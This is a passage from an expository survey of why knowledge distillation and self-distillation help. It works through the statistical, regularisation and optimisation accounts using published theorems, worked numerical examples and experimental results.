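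Menon and colleagues use a standard result to connect this variance to generalisation. With high probability, the risk exceeds the training loss by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{V \log(M/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the losses in the training set, $M$ measures how rich the student's set of possible functions is, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Less noisy targets reduce $V$, which reduces the term that shrinks more slowly as data accumulates. In a synthetic test with two overlapping clouds of points, where $p^*$ can be calculated, linear students trained on the Bayes probabilities were more accurate than those trained on hard labels, mainly when there were few examples. In another test, the gain grew as the clouds moved closer together and the labels became more random.

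*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that none of this explains why the student's accuracy should improve. The objection is fair to the theorem, which bounds the expected loss, while accuracy depends only on which class the student ranks first. A student could improve its estimate for the blurred photograph from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing its answer. Less noise should improve accuracy when it keeps the student from ranking the wrong class first, but the theory does not predict how often that happens.

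### What makes a good teacher

Real teachers do not know $p^*$. Let $p^t(x)$ be the teacher's soft label and $\widetilde{R}(f)$ the student's training loss on those labels. Menon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widetilde{R}(f)-R(f))^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] + C\Big(\|\mathbb{E}[p^t(x)]-p^*(x)\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}[p^t(x)]\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. The first term shrinks as the student gets more examples. The terms in the large brackets do not. They are the teacher's squared bias, which measures how far its probabilities are from the truth on average, and its variance, which measures how much those probabilities would change if it had trained on different data. A larger teacher may have less bias and more variance, so the best teacher need not be the largest one.

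Hard labels, by contrast, are noisy but unbiased, so with enough examples the noise averages out, whereas a teacher's bias remains. *Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, applies this to a student with unlimited unlabelled data. Such a student can fit the teacher with almost no statistical error, so it benefits only if the teacher's bias is smaller than the error it would have made by learning from the limited labelled data.

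The bound also implies that accuracy is not enough to make a good teacher. If one teacher gives the blurred photograph a 0.99 probability of being a cat and another gives it 0.65, both answer "cat" and are equally accurate here, but the squared error of the first teacher's probabilities is more than thirty times that of the second's. Menon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by distorting the true probabilities without changing which class was most probable. All the resulting teachers had the same accuracy, and the undistorted one produced the best student.

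On real images, they distilled ResNet networks of six depths, from 8 to 56 layers, into an 8-layer student on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their log loss on test data rose and their calibration worsened. (A well-calibrated teacher is right, for example, 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.) The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The general trend also held for students with 14 and 20 layers, which counts against explaining it by the mismatch in size between a deep teacher and a shallow student. Calibration is a weaker requirement than the bound imposes. A teacher that gave every image the overall class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would not help a student distinguish between images.

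*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) compares students of Bayesian teachers with students of ordinary ones. A Bayesian teacher accounts for uncertainty about its weights, typically by averaging predictions over many plausible settings of them, which tends to make its probabilities less overconfident. These probabilities are still only estimates of the Bayes probabilities. Across six pairs of image networks at temperature 1, the students of Bayesian teachers were 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate. With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, student accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.3%. The statistical account predicts this result, but so does the missing-features account if the averaged networks have learned different features, because the teacher is then a kind of ensemble.

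### Where a better estimate can come from

The account requires a teacher that knows more about $p^*$ than the student could learn from the hard labels. The teacher may know more because it was given information that the student never receives. Lopez-Paz, Schölkopf, Bottou and Vapnik linked distillation to "privileged information", which is available during training but not afterwards, such as a doctor's written report on a scan. A teacher that reads the report can pass on what it learned, through its soft labels, to a student that sees only the scan. They argue that such labels can speed up learning, so that the student's excess error falls at close to $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that means an excess error of 0.0001 rather than 0.01. Menon and colleagues call the analysis elegant but point out that it assumes the faster learning without establishing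 when or why it occurs. Their own variance argument offers one possible reason.

Menon and colleagues' bound for an imperfect teacher assumes that teacher and student train on separate examples, as they do when a teacher labels a large collection of new images. In self-distillation they usually train on the same examples, and the 2020 paper states that its results do not directly apply there. The problem is overfitting, because a teacher that has memorised "dog" for the blurred photograph passes the same randomly drawn label on to the student.

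Dao, Kamath, Syrgkanis and Mackey addressed the teacher's overfitting by treating distillation as semiparametric inference, in which estimating the quantity of interest requires first estimating another, called the nuisance. Here the best student is the target, the true class probabilities are the nuisance, and the teacher supplies a rough estimate of them. The standard remedy for overfitting in the nuisance estimate is cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and labels each part with a teacher trained only on the others. No teacher then labels an example whose hard label it has seen. This lets the statistical account work with a single dataset, but ordinary self-distillation often helps even without cross-fitting.

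### Self-distillation when some labels are wrong

A teacher can also improve on the hard labels it was trained on if something stops it from fitting them exactly. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked this out for linear regression. The observed label is a linear function of the input plus random noise with variance $\gamma^2$. The teacher fits these labels with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The student has the same form and penalty, and trains with teacher weight $w$.

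The effect differs between directions in the data, meaning particular combinations of the inputs. Let $c = \lambda/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the training inputs vary in a given direction. The penalty shrinks the teacher's coefficient there by a factor $1/(1+c)$, and the student's coefficient is the teacher's multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{wc}{1+c}.$$

Where the data varies a lot, $c$ is small and the student barely differs from the teacher. Where the data varies little, noise dominates the teacher's estimate, and the student shrinks that estimate further. Increasing $w$ therefore reduces variance and increases bias.

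In a direction with $c = 1$ and a true coefficient of 1, if the noise variance equals $\lambda$, distillation raises the expected squared error from 0.50 for the teacher to 0.63 for a student trained only on the teacher's predictions. If the noise variance is four times $\lambda$, distillation lowers the error from 1.25 to 0.81.

In the second case the best teacher weight is 1.2. A weight above 1 puts a negative weight on the original labels, which Das and Sanghavi call "anti-learning". With $w = 1.5$, for example, a label of 1 and a teacher's prediction of 0.6 combine into a target of 0.4. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best weight rises with the noise and exceeds 1 when there is enough noise. In their classification experiments with 30% or 50% of the training labels corrupted, weights above 1 also worked better than weights between 0 and 1 on several datasets.

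Increasing the teacher's penalty would achieve part of this gain without distillation. In the example with one direction, the best student has an error of 0.80, and a teacher with four times the penalty would reach the same error. Self-distillation can beat the best choice of penalty only when there are several directions, because its advantage comes from changing how the shrinkage is spread among them. Das and Sanghavi show that it beats the best penalty when, for example, the signal is strongest in the directions where the data varies most and the noise is large enough. They also show that in some problems it never does, whatever the noise level.

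For two-class classification with cross-entropy loss, they identify a range of label corruption within which the student is more accurate than its teacher, under assumptions about the geometry of the data. For several classes, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* offers the intuition that repeated self-distillation averages the labels of examples with similar features. If a cat is mislabelled as a dog but its features resemble those of correctly labelled cats, the averaging moves its target back towards "cat". Both papers study models with fixed features, so the student's gain cannot come from learning new ones.

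### Bounds from information theory

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, May 2026) examines how a student's generalisation depends on its teacher's. Its bounds concern the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. The training loss is measured against the true labels for the teacher and against the teacher's labels for the student.

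They treat training as a random process that produces a dataset and a model together. The "distillation divergence" $K_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the student's process and the teacher's. It has two parts, one for the difference between the teacher's labels and the real ones and one for the difference between the two training procedures. The main results are

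$$\mathrm{gen}_S \le \mathrm{gen}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K_n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{gen}_S \ge c\,\mathrm{gen}_T - \frac{K_n}{\eta},$$

where $\mathrm{gen}_S$ and $\mathrm{gen}_T$ are the student's and teacher's expected gaps.

The upper bound assumes that the teacher's gap is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. This holds if the loss is bounded and replacing one training example changes the trained teacher's loss only slightly. When that change is of order $1/n$ for $n$ examples, $\sigma$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The lower bound assumes a "central condition", with constants $\eta$ and $c \le 1$, which limits how often the teacher's gap falls far below its average.

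The upper bound implies that a student whose training process stays close to its teacher's cannot have a much larger gap. This bound cannot prove that a student generalises better, because its right-hand side is never less than the teacher's gap. The lower bound implies that a student can have a much smaller gap than a poorly generalising teacher only if $K_n$ is large. A large $K_n$ allows such an improvement but does not make it likely. The need for a large $K_n$ resembles Stanton and colleagues' point that a student has to depart from its teacher to beat it.

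In a linear example with Gaussian noise, Li and He split a bound on $K_n$ into interpretable terms. These include the teacher's bias and variance, as in Menon and colleagues' bound, and a term for the error that arises when the student is too limited to represent what the teacher has learned. This last term grows in proportion to $n$, which cancels the shrinking of $\sigma$, so the penalty for a limited student need not vanish however much data there is.

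These results bear only loosely on the puzzle of distillation. They compare the student with its teacher, not with the same network trained alone. A student that fits its training labels badly can also have a small gap but a high error. $K_n$ is finite only if the teacher's process could also produce any dataset or model that the student's process produces. In ordinary classification the real labels are hard and the teacher's are soft, so the two datasets never coincide, $K_n$ is infinite and neither bound constrains anything. The linear example avoids this because its labels are continuous and the teacher's labels carry the same random noise as the real ones. Li and He report no experiments and leave for future work whether $K_n$ tracks the gaps of real networks.

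### Clean labels and a teacher that fits them perfectly

The statistical account is hardest to defend for self-distillation on standard image datasets. Very few of the labels are wrong, and the teacher has usually fitted all of them. Its outputs on the training images are therefore nearly the same as the hard labels, so there seems to be little noise to remove and no better estimate to replace the labels with. Yet Furlanello and colleagues trained students that outperformed their teachers on CIFAR-100 in this situation.

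One reply is that a correct label can still be a random draw. In the 2020 version of their paper, Menon and colleagues explicitly set aside labelling errors and consider only the uncertainty that remains when every label is correct. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to identify. Slight ambiguity can also produce more variance than greater ambiguity. If the true and predicted probabilities are both 0.99, the variance of the log loss is about 0.21, compared with 0.15 at 0.7, because the rare other label produces a large loss when it occurs. The variance falls below 0.05 at 0.999 and is zero for an unambiguous image. The speed-up that Xie and colleagues derive also shrinks as the ambiguity disappears.

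An image's ambiguity does not help the student if the teacher has memorised the sampled label. Defenders of the account respond that a higher temperature can help. Suppose a teacher's logits for a training image are 12 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for car. At temperature 1, cat gets a probability of 0.9997, which is practically a hard label. At temperature 4, dog gets 0.11 and car 0.04. Fitting the label "cat" makes the cat logit high but does little to fix the order of the other two. That order reflects what the teacher learned from other images, and a higher temperature makes it visible to the student.

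Menon and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 5 when distilling a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one on CIFAR-100. The teacher's probabilities on test images had the lowest squared error at temperature 2, but the best student came from temperature 3. They attribute the mismatch to their theory giving only an upper bound on the student's error. Another possible reason is that a teacher is more confident on images it has trained on than on test images, so the labels the student learns from need more softening.

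This experiment supports the account for a smaller student, but temperature is a crude way to recover $p^*$. Raising it softens the labels of perfectly clear photographs as well as blurred ones, and a clear photograph's softened label is further from $p^*$ than its hard label was. If such labels still help, the student must be gaining something other than a better estimate of $p^*$. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, where no image is ambiguous, the student gains a feature it would otherwise have missed.

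Das and Sanghavi came closest to isolating the statistical effect, because they retrained only the final layer of a network on fixed features. Students trained purely on the teacher's predictions did no better than their teachers when no labels were corrupted, and the gains grew steadily as corruption increased. The images were presumably about as ambiguous as any others, so ambiguity alone was not enough to produce a gain. Furlanello and colleagues retrained every layer, and their students did improve with clean labels. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that removing label noise explains the gains from self-distillation well when many labels are wrong but poorly when nearly all are right.

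## The regularisation account: distillation as a pull towards simpler functions

Mobahi and colleagues offer an explanation of self-distillation that does not require the teacher to have any information beyond its training labels. In their analysis, training favours simple functions, so the teacher's predictions are a slightly simplified version of those labels. Training a student on these predictions in the same way simplifies them again, which amounts to extra regularisation.

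### One fit, component by component

The setting is regression, where each of the $K$ training inputs $x_k$ has a number $y_k$ as its label. Training picks a function from a Hilbert space, a space of functions that has lengths and angles much as ordinary space does. Many functions in such a space pass close to all $K$ points. Mobahi and colleagues choose the one with the smallest penalty $R(f)$ among those that fit well enough:

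$$\min_f R(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(f(x_k)-y_k\big)^2 \le \epsilon.$$

In their main example $R(f)$ adds up the squared second derivative along the curve, so a wiggly curve costs more than a smooth one. The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how much training error the model may leave. The same function also minimises the training error plus $c\,R(f)$ for some positive number $c$, and this version has an exact solution:

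$$f(x) = g_x^\top (cI + G)^{-1} y.$$

The penalty defines a measure of similarity between inputs. The matrix $G$ holds this similarity for every pair of training inputs, and $g_x$ lists it for a new input $x$ and each training input.

The solution is easier to understand one eigenvector of $G$ at a time. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training inputs, and its eigenvalue $d$ measures how cheap the pattern is. Giving a pattern the coefficient $a$ costs $a^2/d$, so smooth patterns have large eigenvalues and jagged ones have small eigenvalues. If the labels contain the pattern with coefficient $z$, the model chooses the $a$ that minimises $(a-z)^2 + c\,a^2/d$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

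$$a = \frac{d}{d+c}\,z.$$

(Here $c$ is the strength of the penalty itself, not the ratio it stood for in Das and Sanghavi's regression.)

In self-distillation, the student's label for this pattern is $a$ instead of $z$. The inputs and penalty are unchanged, so the patterns and eigenvalues are too. The new fit therefore multiplies the coefficient by $d/(d+c)$ a second time, and each further round multiplies it by the same factor again.

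### Why a few rounds help and many hurt

Suppose $c$ stays at 0.1 and the labels contain a smooth pattern with eigenvalue 1 and a jagged pattern with eigenvalue 0.1. The first fit keeps 0.91 of the smooth pattern and 0.50 of the jagged one. After three fits (ordinary training and two rounds of distillation), 0.75 of the smooth pattern remains but only 0.125 of the jagged one.

This helps if the smooth pattern is real and the jagged one is mostly noise. Let the true coefficients be 1 and 0, and let label noise add a random error with variance 0.2 to each. A fit that keeps a share $s$ of a pattern with true coefficient $\theta$ has an expected squared error of $(1-s)^2\theta^2 + 0.2s^2$. Adding the errors for the two patterns gives the last column:

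| Number of fits | Share of smooth pattern kept | Share of jagged pattern kept | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the teacher) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.407 |

The first round of distillation removes much of the remaining noise while barely shrinking the signal. By the fourth fit, hardly any of the jagged noise is left, so further rounds mostly shrink the signal. After ten fits, the error is slightly higher than the raw labels' error of 0.4.

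With a fixed $c$ the coefficients approach zero but never reach it. In the paper, $\epsilon$ is fixed and $c$ has to adjust. Each round's labels are smaller than the last, so the same tolerance allows the model to ignore a larger share of them, and $c$ rises. If both label coefficients start at 1 and the first fit has $c = 0.1$, the second fit needs a $c$ of about 0.48 and the third about 4.4. The shares kept fall to 0.61 and 0.09, and then to 0.11 and 0.002. At the fourth fit the labels are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is within the tolerance. It has the lowest possible penalty, so the model chooses it, and every later student does the same. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this collapse must eventually happen, but not before

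$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\|y\|}{\sqrt{K\epsilon}} - 1\right)$$

rounds, where $\|y\|$ is the length of the vector of original labels and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

A smaller tolerance delays the collapse and lets distillation favour the large eigenvalues more strongly over the rounds that the bound guarantees. At a tolerance of exactly zero, however, this effect disappears, because the teacher reproduces its labels perfectly and the student solves the same problem as the teacher.

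Mobahi and colleagues illustrated the theory with eleven noisy points from a sine curve. The fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after three rounds of distillation. They also ran more than ten rounds with ResNet and VGG image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy rose and then declined. The decline is evidence for this account over Allen-Zhu and Li's counting argument, in which a further round can only add features.

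### The true labels as an anchor

Mobahi and colleagues' students never see the true labels again after the first fit, which corresponds to a teacher weight of $w = 1$. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, studied what happens when each student trains on a mixture of its teacher's predictions and the true labels. If the previous model kept a share $s$ of a pattern, the next one keeps

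$$\frac{d}{d+c}\,\big(ws + 1 - w\big).$$

Each round gives the original labels a weight of $1-w$, so the shares shrink more slowly and settle above zero. With a fixed $w$ below 1, repeated distillation converges to the solution of ordinary kernel ridge regression with penalty $c/(1-w)$. In the example above, with $w = 0.75$, the effective penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the shares settle at 0.71 and 0.20.

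The true labels also weaken the preference for smooth patterns. When $w = 1$, the ratio of the share kept of a smooth pattern to the share kept of a jagged one grows in every round. With true labels in the mixture, Borup and Andersen cannot guarantee this growth. Over infinitely many rounds, the solution approaches one that a single fit with a larger ordinary penalty could have produced.

They also derived the weight that minimises validation error in each round. On a noisy sine curve much like Mobahi and colleagues', one round with the best weight was effectively enough, and later rounds changed the fitted curve very little. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, weights estimated with an adapted version of their formula performed about as well as the best fixed weight from a grid search.

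### Does distillation beat a better-tuned penalty?

As in Das and Sanghavi's regression, a larger penalty achieves part of the gain without distillation. In the two-pattern example, the expected error is 0.224 at the original penalty and falls to 0.178 after three fits. A single fit with the best penalty, about 0.28, has an expected error of 0.184, so tuning the penalty achieves about 87% of the improvement.

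The rest again comes from how the shrinkage is divided between the smooth and jagged patterns. A single fit can keep at most ten times as large a share of the smooth pattern as of the jagged one, however large $c$ becomes, because ten is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Four fits at $c = 0.1$ exceed this limit, with a ratio of 10.9. Mobahi and colleagues prove that several rounds are equivalent to one ordinary fit with a different kernel, so distillation changes which functions count as simple as well as how strongly the model prefers them. They also trained networks from scratch, stopping each when it reached the training loss of a distilled network. The test accuracies differed, which suggests that distillation is not just early stopping. The experiment did not compare distillation with a carefully tuned penalty.

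Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, answer the question exactly for one round of self-distillation in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. Let $R(c)$ now stand for the teacher's expected squared error on test data, and let $D(c)$ be the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on them. The best teacher weight and the resulting error are

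$$w^* = -\frac{c}{2}\,\frac{R'(c)}{D(c)}, \qquad R_{\text{student}} = R(c) - \frac{c^2}{4}\,\frac{R'(c)^2}{D(c)}.$$

In this model, one round of self-distillation corrects a badly chosen penalty. If the penalty is too small, a larger one would lower the test error, so the derivative $R'(c)$ is negative. The best weight is then positive, and the student moves towards the teacher's smoother predictions. If the penalty is too large, the best weight is negative and the student moves away from those predictions, which undoes some of the shrinkage. At the best penalty, both the derivative and the gain from distillation are zero. The result needs no assumptions about how the data arose, and it holds even if the test data come from a different distribution.

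A student with a different penalty might still beat the best ridge model. Dang and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees this, based on how sharply the teacher's error curves around its minimum, and checked it on four datasets. Distillation beat the best ridge model on BlogFeedback and Air Quality, but not on Communities and Crime or on CIFAR-10 images represented by the features of a pretrained ResNet. When both the inputs and the true coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, no student can beat the best ridge model, because that model is already optimal.

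*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) considers a student that learns from the teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled inputs. Combining the teacher's and student's predictions in the best proportion beats the teacher for almost every pair of teacher and student penalties. But the teacher's outputs and the unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine that proportion, and adding more unlabelled data can make the combination worse.

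### Repeated rounds with free weights

Much larger gains are possible with several rounds, each with its own weight. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, study linear regression with $n$ examples, label noise of variance $\gamma^2$ and inputs that vary in $r$ independent directions. They construct a family of problems in which $r$ rounds with well-chosen weights have an excess error (the error beyond the unavoidable noise) of at most

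$$\frac{\gamma^2}{n},$$

whereas ridge regression has at least $0.98\,r\gamma^2/n$ for every possible penalty. With 100 directions, repeated distillation is at least 98 times better. The theorem also states that a single round has an excess error of at least $(0.99/2^9)\,r\gamma^2/n$. That constant is so small that the theorem separates many rounds from one only when $r$ exceeds about 517.

Distillation improves on ridge regression here because it has more parameters to tune. Ridge regression has one, which sets the shrinkage in every direction. Each round of distillation adds another, so $r$ rounds can give all $r$ directions their ideal shrinkage. The theorem requires the inputs to vary by a different amount in each direction, since distillation cannot treat two directions differently if the data vary equally in both. It also requires the true coefficients to lie along just one of the directions.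 If the signal is equally strong in all of them, distillation cannot improve on a well-tuned ridge penalty, which already produces the ideal shrinkage.

Pareek and colleagues tested up to two rounds of distillation on three public regression datasets from the UCI repository, tuning the penalty separately for each method. On Air Quality, the mean squared error was 2.01 for the best ridge model, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, which is 47% lower than the ridge model's. Two rounds also helped on a dataset of airfoil noise, but distillation gave no improvement on a dataset of household appliance energy use.

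The 47% is a real gain over a tuned penalty, but it is weak evidence about ordinary distillation, because the best weights on Air Quality were −0.9 and −16.2, outside the normal range of 0 to 1. The final student's target was therefore 17.2 times the true label minus 16.2 times the previous model's prediction, and its penalty was ten times the best ridge penalty. This procedure shrinks everything heavily and then restores selected directions, whereas with weights between 0 and 1 a further round can only shrink. Air Quality may also be unusual, since in Dang and colleagues' version the test data had drifted away from the training data over time.

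The results for classification are less favourable once every stage is tuned. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) analysed linear classifiers that separate two overlapping clouds of points, some of them mislabelled. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which gives precise predictions but not a rigorous proof, and confirmed the predictions in simulations. When all labels were correct, one round of distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. The gains were larger when some labels were wrong, mainly because the teacher corrected them. Too many rounds again made the result worse. In this model, therefore, most of the benefit that distillation adds to a tuned penalty comes from the noise removal described by the statistical account.

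### When a teacher's labels beat the true ones

Regularisation can also make a teacher's labels better than the true labels for reasons other than noise. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear student with more coefficients than training examples. Of all the solutions that fit its labels exactly, the student takes the one with the smallest coefficients. This choice acts as an implicit regulariser. On average the student recovers only a share $s_i$ of the coefficient in direction $i$, and the share is smaller in directions where the inputs vary less.

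A teacher can compensate for this in advance. Ildiz and colleagues show that the best teacher does not use the true coefficients but multiplies each of them by

$$\left(s_i + \frac{\Omega}{1-\Omega}\cdot\frac{(1-s_i)^2}{s_i}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

If the variance of the inputs falls as $1/i^2$ from one direction to the next, $\Omega$ is about one half. The best teacher then exaggerates a coefficient by 18% where the student would recover 80% of it, leaves it unchanged where the student would recover half, and cuts it to 29% of its true value where the student would recover only 20%. The exaggeration in strong directions offsets the student's shrinkage. Cutting the coefficients in weak directions helps because the student learns little there, and fitting them adds error elsewhere.

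Even a teacher that only lacks the weakest features can give better labels than the true ones. In this example, the teacher should drop every direction in which the student would recover less than about 29%. The benefit does not come from cleaner targets, because the teacher's labels carry as much random noise as the true ones and the formula for the best teacher does not involve the amount of noise.

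The benefit disappears if there are more examples than coefficients, or if the inputs vary equally in all directions. When the variances and the signal both follow power laws, the best teacher lowers the error but does not change how fast it falls with more data. The theorem shows only that a better teacher exists, and finding it requires the true coefficients, which a real teacher has to estimate. Ildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using labels from much smaller networks. It outperformed those networks but not a ResNet-50 trained on the true labels, a failure they attribute to the small networks not dropping the right features.

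### From fixed features to neural networks

The exact results depend heavily on squared loss, which makes a model's predictions proportional to its labels, so each round multiplies a coefficient by a simple factor. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, point out that the theorems of Mobahi and colleagues and of Borup and Andersen do not directly apply to image classifiers, which usually train with cross-entropy. This gap is narrowing. Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in test accuracy with cross-entropy, and *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* proves that combining teacher and student can beat both of them in two-class logistic regression. As with the statistical account, lower error need not mean higher accuracy, since only uneven shrinkage can change which class scores highest.

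The theory is also restricted to models with fixed features. Allen-Zhu and Li object that self-distillation hardly helps kernel models on image data, although these are the models the theory describes. Mobahi and colleagues use kernels to connect their theorem to deep learning. A very wide network trained in small steps with squared loss behaves like a kernel model, so the theorem should carry over to it. But if distillation does little for kernel models themselves, this argument cannot explain why it does more for networks.

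A defender can answer that the theory does not predict a gain for every kernel model. Dang and colleagues' formula gives no gain from one round of distillation at the best penalty, and in their CIFAR-10 test distillation improved on badly chosen penalties but could not beat the best one. A kernel model has a single penalty that is easy to tune, whereas a deep network has many settings that affect regularisation, including weight decay, learning rate and training time, so it is less likely to have the best combination. The defender could add that a network may also simplify its function while its features change, but the existing theorems do not cover that case.

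The first answer implies that the gain should shrink as the teacher's training improves, and some evidence supports this. Pham and colleagues note that the early experiments used weak networks. Mobahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 rose from 80.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10, while Pham and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 reached 95.56% without a teacher and 95.84% with self-distillation, a smaller gain from a much better start. On CIFAR-100, however, the gain grew when they added strong data augmentation, which is itself a regulariser. Self-distillation raised accuracy from 76.30% to 77.73% without the augmentation and from 78.22% to 80.71% with it. This does not refute the account, because tuning is never complete for a deep network, but if distillation only made up for a shortage of regularisation, the gain should have shrunk. Pham and colleagues favour a related explanation, that distillation leads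 to flatter minima of the loss.

Under this account, distillation also leaves the solution unchanged when there is no regularisation to amplify. With $c = 0$ the factor $d/(d+c)$ is 1, and the student's solution is the same as the teacher's. Xie and colleagues prove a broader version for generalised linear models without a penalty, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Even when the student uses only some of the teacher's input variables, training it on the teacher's predictions gives the same solution as training it on the true labels. In linear regression, this is because projecting the labels onto the teacher's space of possible predictions and then onto the student's smaller space gives the same point as projecting them directly onto the student's space. Any advantage of distillation in these models must come from how quickly training reaches the solution.

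## The optimisation account: distillation as faster learning

Xie and colleagues argue that distillation speeds up training without changing the solution it reaches. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. When a label is partly random, the adjustment is too, and the student needs many examples before the random parts average out. A teacher's prediction doesn't have this randomness, so each adjustment is more accurate.

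### How label noise slows the student

The main theorems concern generalised linear models. The teacher uses all the input variables $x$, while the student uses only some of them, $v$. For every input the teacher predicts the true average label $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, and the student trains on these predictions alone ($w = 1$).

In a simple linear example, the label is $y = 2v + u + \varepsilon$. The student receives only $v$, which has variance 1, and has to learn its coefficient, 2. The term $u$ is an independent signal with variance 0.25, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. With ordinary labels, the student's target differs from $2v$ by $u + \varepsilon$, which has variance 1.25. The teacher receives both $v$ and $u$ and predicts $2v + u$, so the distilled student's target differs from $2v$ only by $u$, which has variance 0.25.

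If the student averages its estimates over $t$ steps, the variance of the average is about $1.25/t$ with ordinary labels and $0.25/t$ with the teacher's. Reducing the standard error to 0.035 takes 1,000 steps with ordinary training and 200 with distillation. The saving is smaller when there is less noise. If $\varepsilon$ had variance 0.01, the two numerators would be 0.26 and 0.25, and distillation would save about 4% of the steps.

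The general result follows from the same split. Even when the student's coefficients are already the best possible, a new example still produces a gradient, because the label differs from the student's prediction. That difference is the sum of the label noise (label minus teacher's prediction) and the signal the student cannot see (teacher's prediction minus student's). The two parts are uncorrelated, since the noise averages zero at every input. Let $C$ be the second-moment matrix of the gradients at the optimum in ordinary training, and $C'$ the same matrix in distillation. Then

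$$C - C' = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\, v v^\top\big].$$

After many steps, the averaged coefficients have a covariance of about $H^{-1} C H^{-1}/t$ in ordinary training and $H^{-1} C' H^{-1}/t$ in distillation, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss and is the same for both. The covariance is therefore never larger in distillation, and distillation's advantage grows with the label variance. Menon and colleagues bound the student's error on new data using the variance of the loss, which depends on the same randomness in the labels. In the optimisation account, this randomness determines how many steps the student needs.

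The theorem assumes that every step uses a new example. Xie and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed dataset that SGD samples repeatedly, with a teacher fitted to the same data. If the dataset is large enough, distillation again has the smaller covariance with high probability.

### A simpler target

Xie and colleagues use a matrix problem to show that distillation can also save steps when there is no randomness in the labels. The student approximates a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix $M$ by $xx^\top$, where $x$ is a vector. The best $x$ points along the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. The teacher is the best rank-$r$ approximation of $M$, which keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues and replaces the others with zero. The best $x$ is the same whether the student fits $M$ or the teacher, because it depends only on $\lambda_1$ and its eigenvector.

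Each step of gradient descent multiplies the student's component along eigenvector $i$ by

$$1 - \eta\big(\|x\|^2 - \lambda_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student starts from a random vector, so its components along the wrong eigenvectors have to die away. They do so faster when $\lambda_i$ is further below $\lambda_1$. Suppose $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_i = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and $x$ already has a length of about 1. With the original matrix the wrong component shrinks by 3% per step. If the teacher has replaced $\lambda_i$ with zero, it shrinks by 10%. A tenfold reduction takes 76 steps in the first case and 22 in the second.

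The teacher keeps eigenvectors 2 to $r$, so these components shrink no faster than before, and reducing them takes most of the training time when high accuracy is required. Distillation can avoid this limit only if $r = 1$, in which case the teacher has already solved the student's problem. The theorem therefore requires many discarded directions, so that removing them quickly matters. For an error tolerance $\epsilon$, the matrix size $n$ must be at least of order $\epsilon^{-c}$, where $c$ depends on the eigenvalues. Distillation then needs no more steps than ordinary training, with at least some fixed probability over the random starting vector.

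The theorem's conditions also imply that the smallest eigenvalue must be more than half the largest, so a single vector captures very little of the matrix. The result describes a student far too small for its task, whose teacher removes detail the student could never have represented.

### Experiments on speed

In logistic regression on synthetic data, the advantage of distillation grew with the label variance, as the theory predicts. It also grew when the student used more of the teacher's input variables, because less of the signal is then hidden from the student and label noise makes up a larger share of what disturbs its training. Distilled students could also take larger steps. With ten input variables, the best initial step size for distillation was 1.0, the largest that Xie and colleagues tried, compared with 0.03 to 0.1 for ordinary training. Distillation was faster even at the best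 step size for ordinary training.

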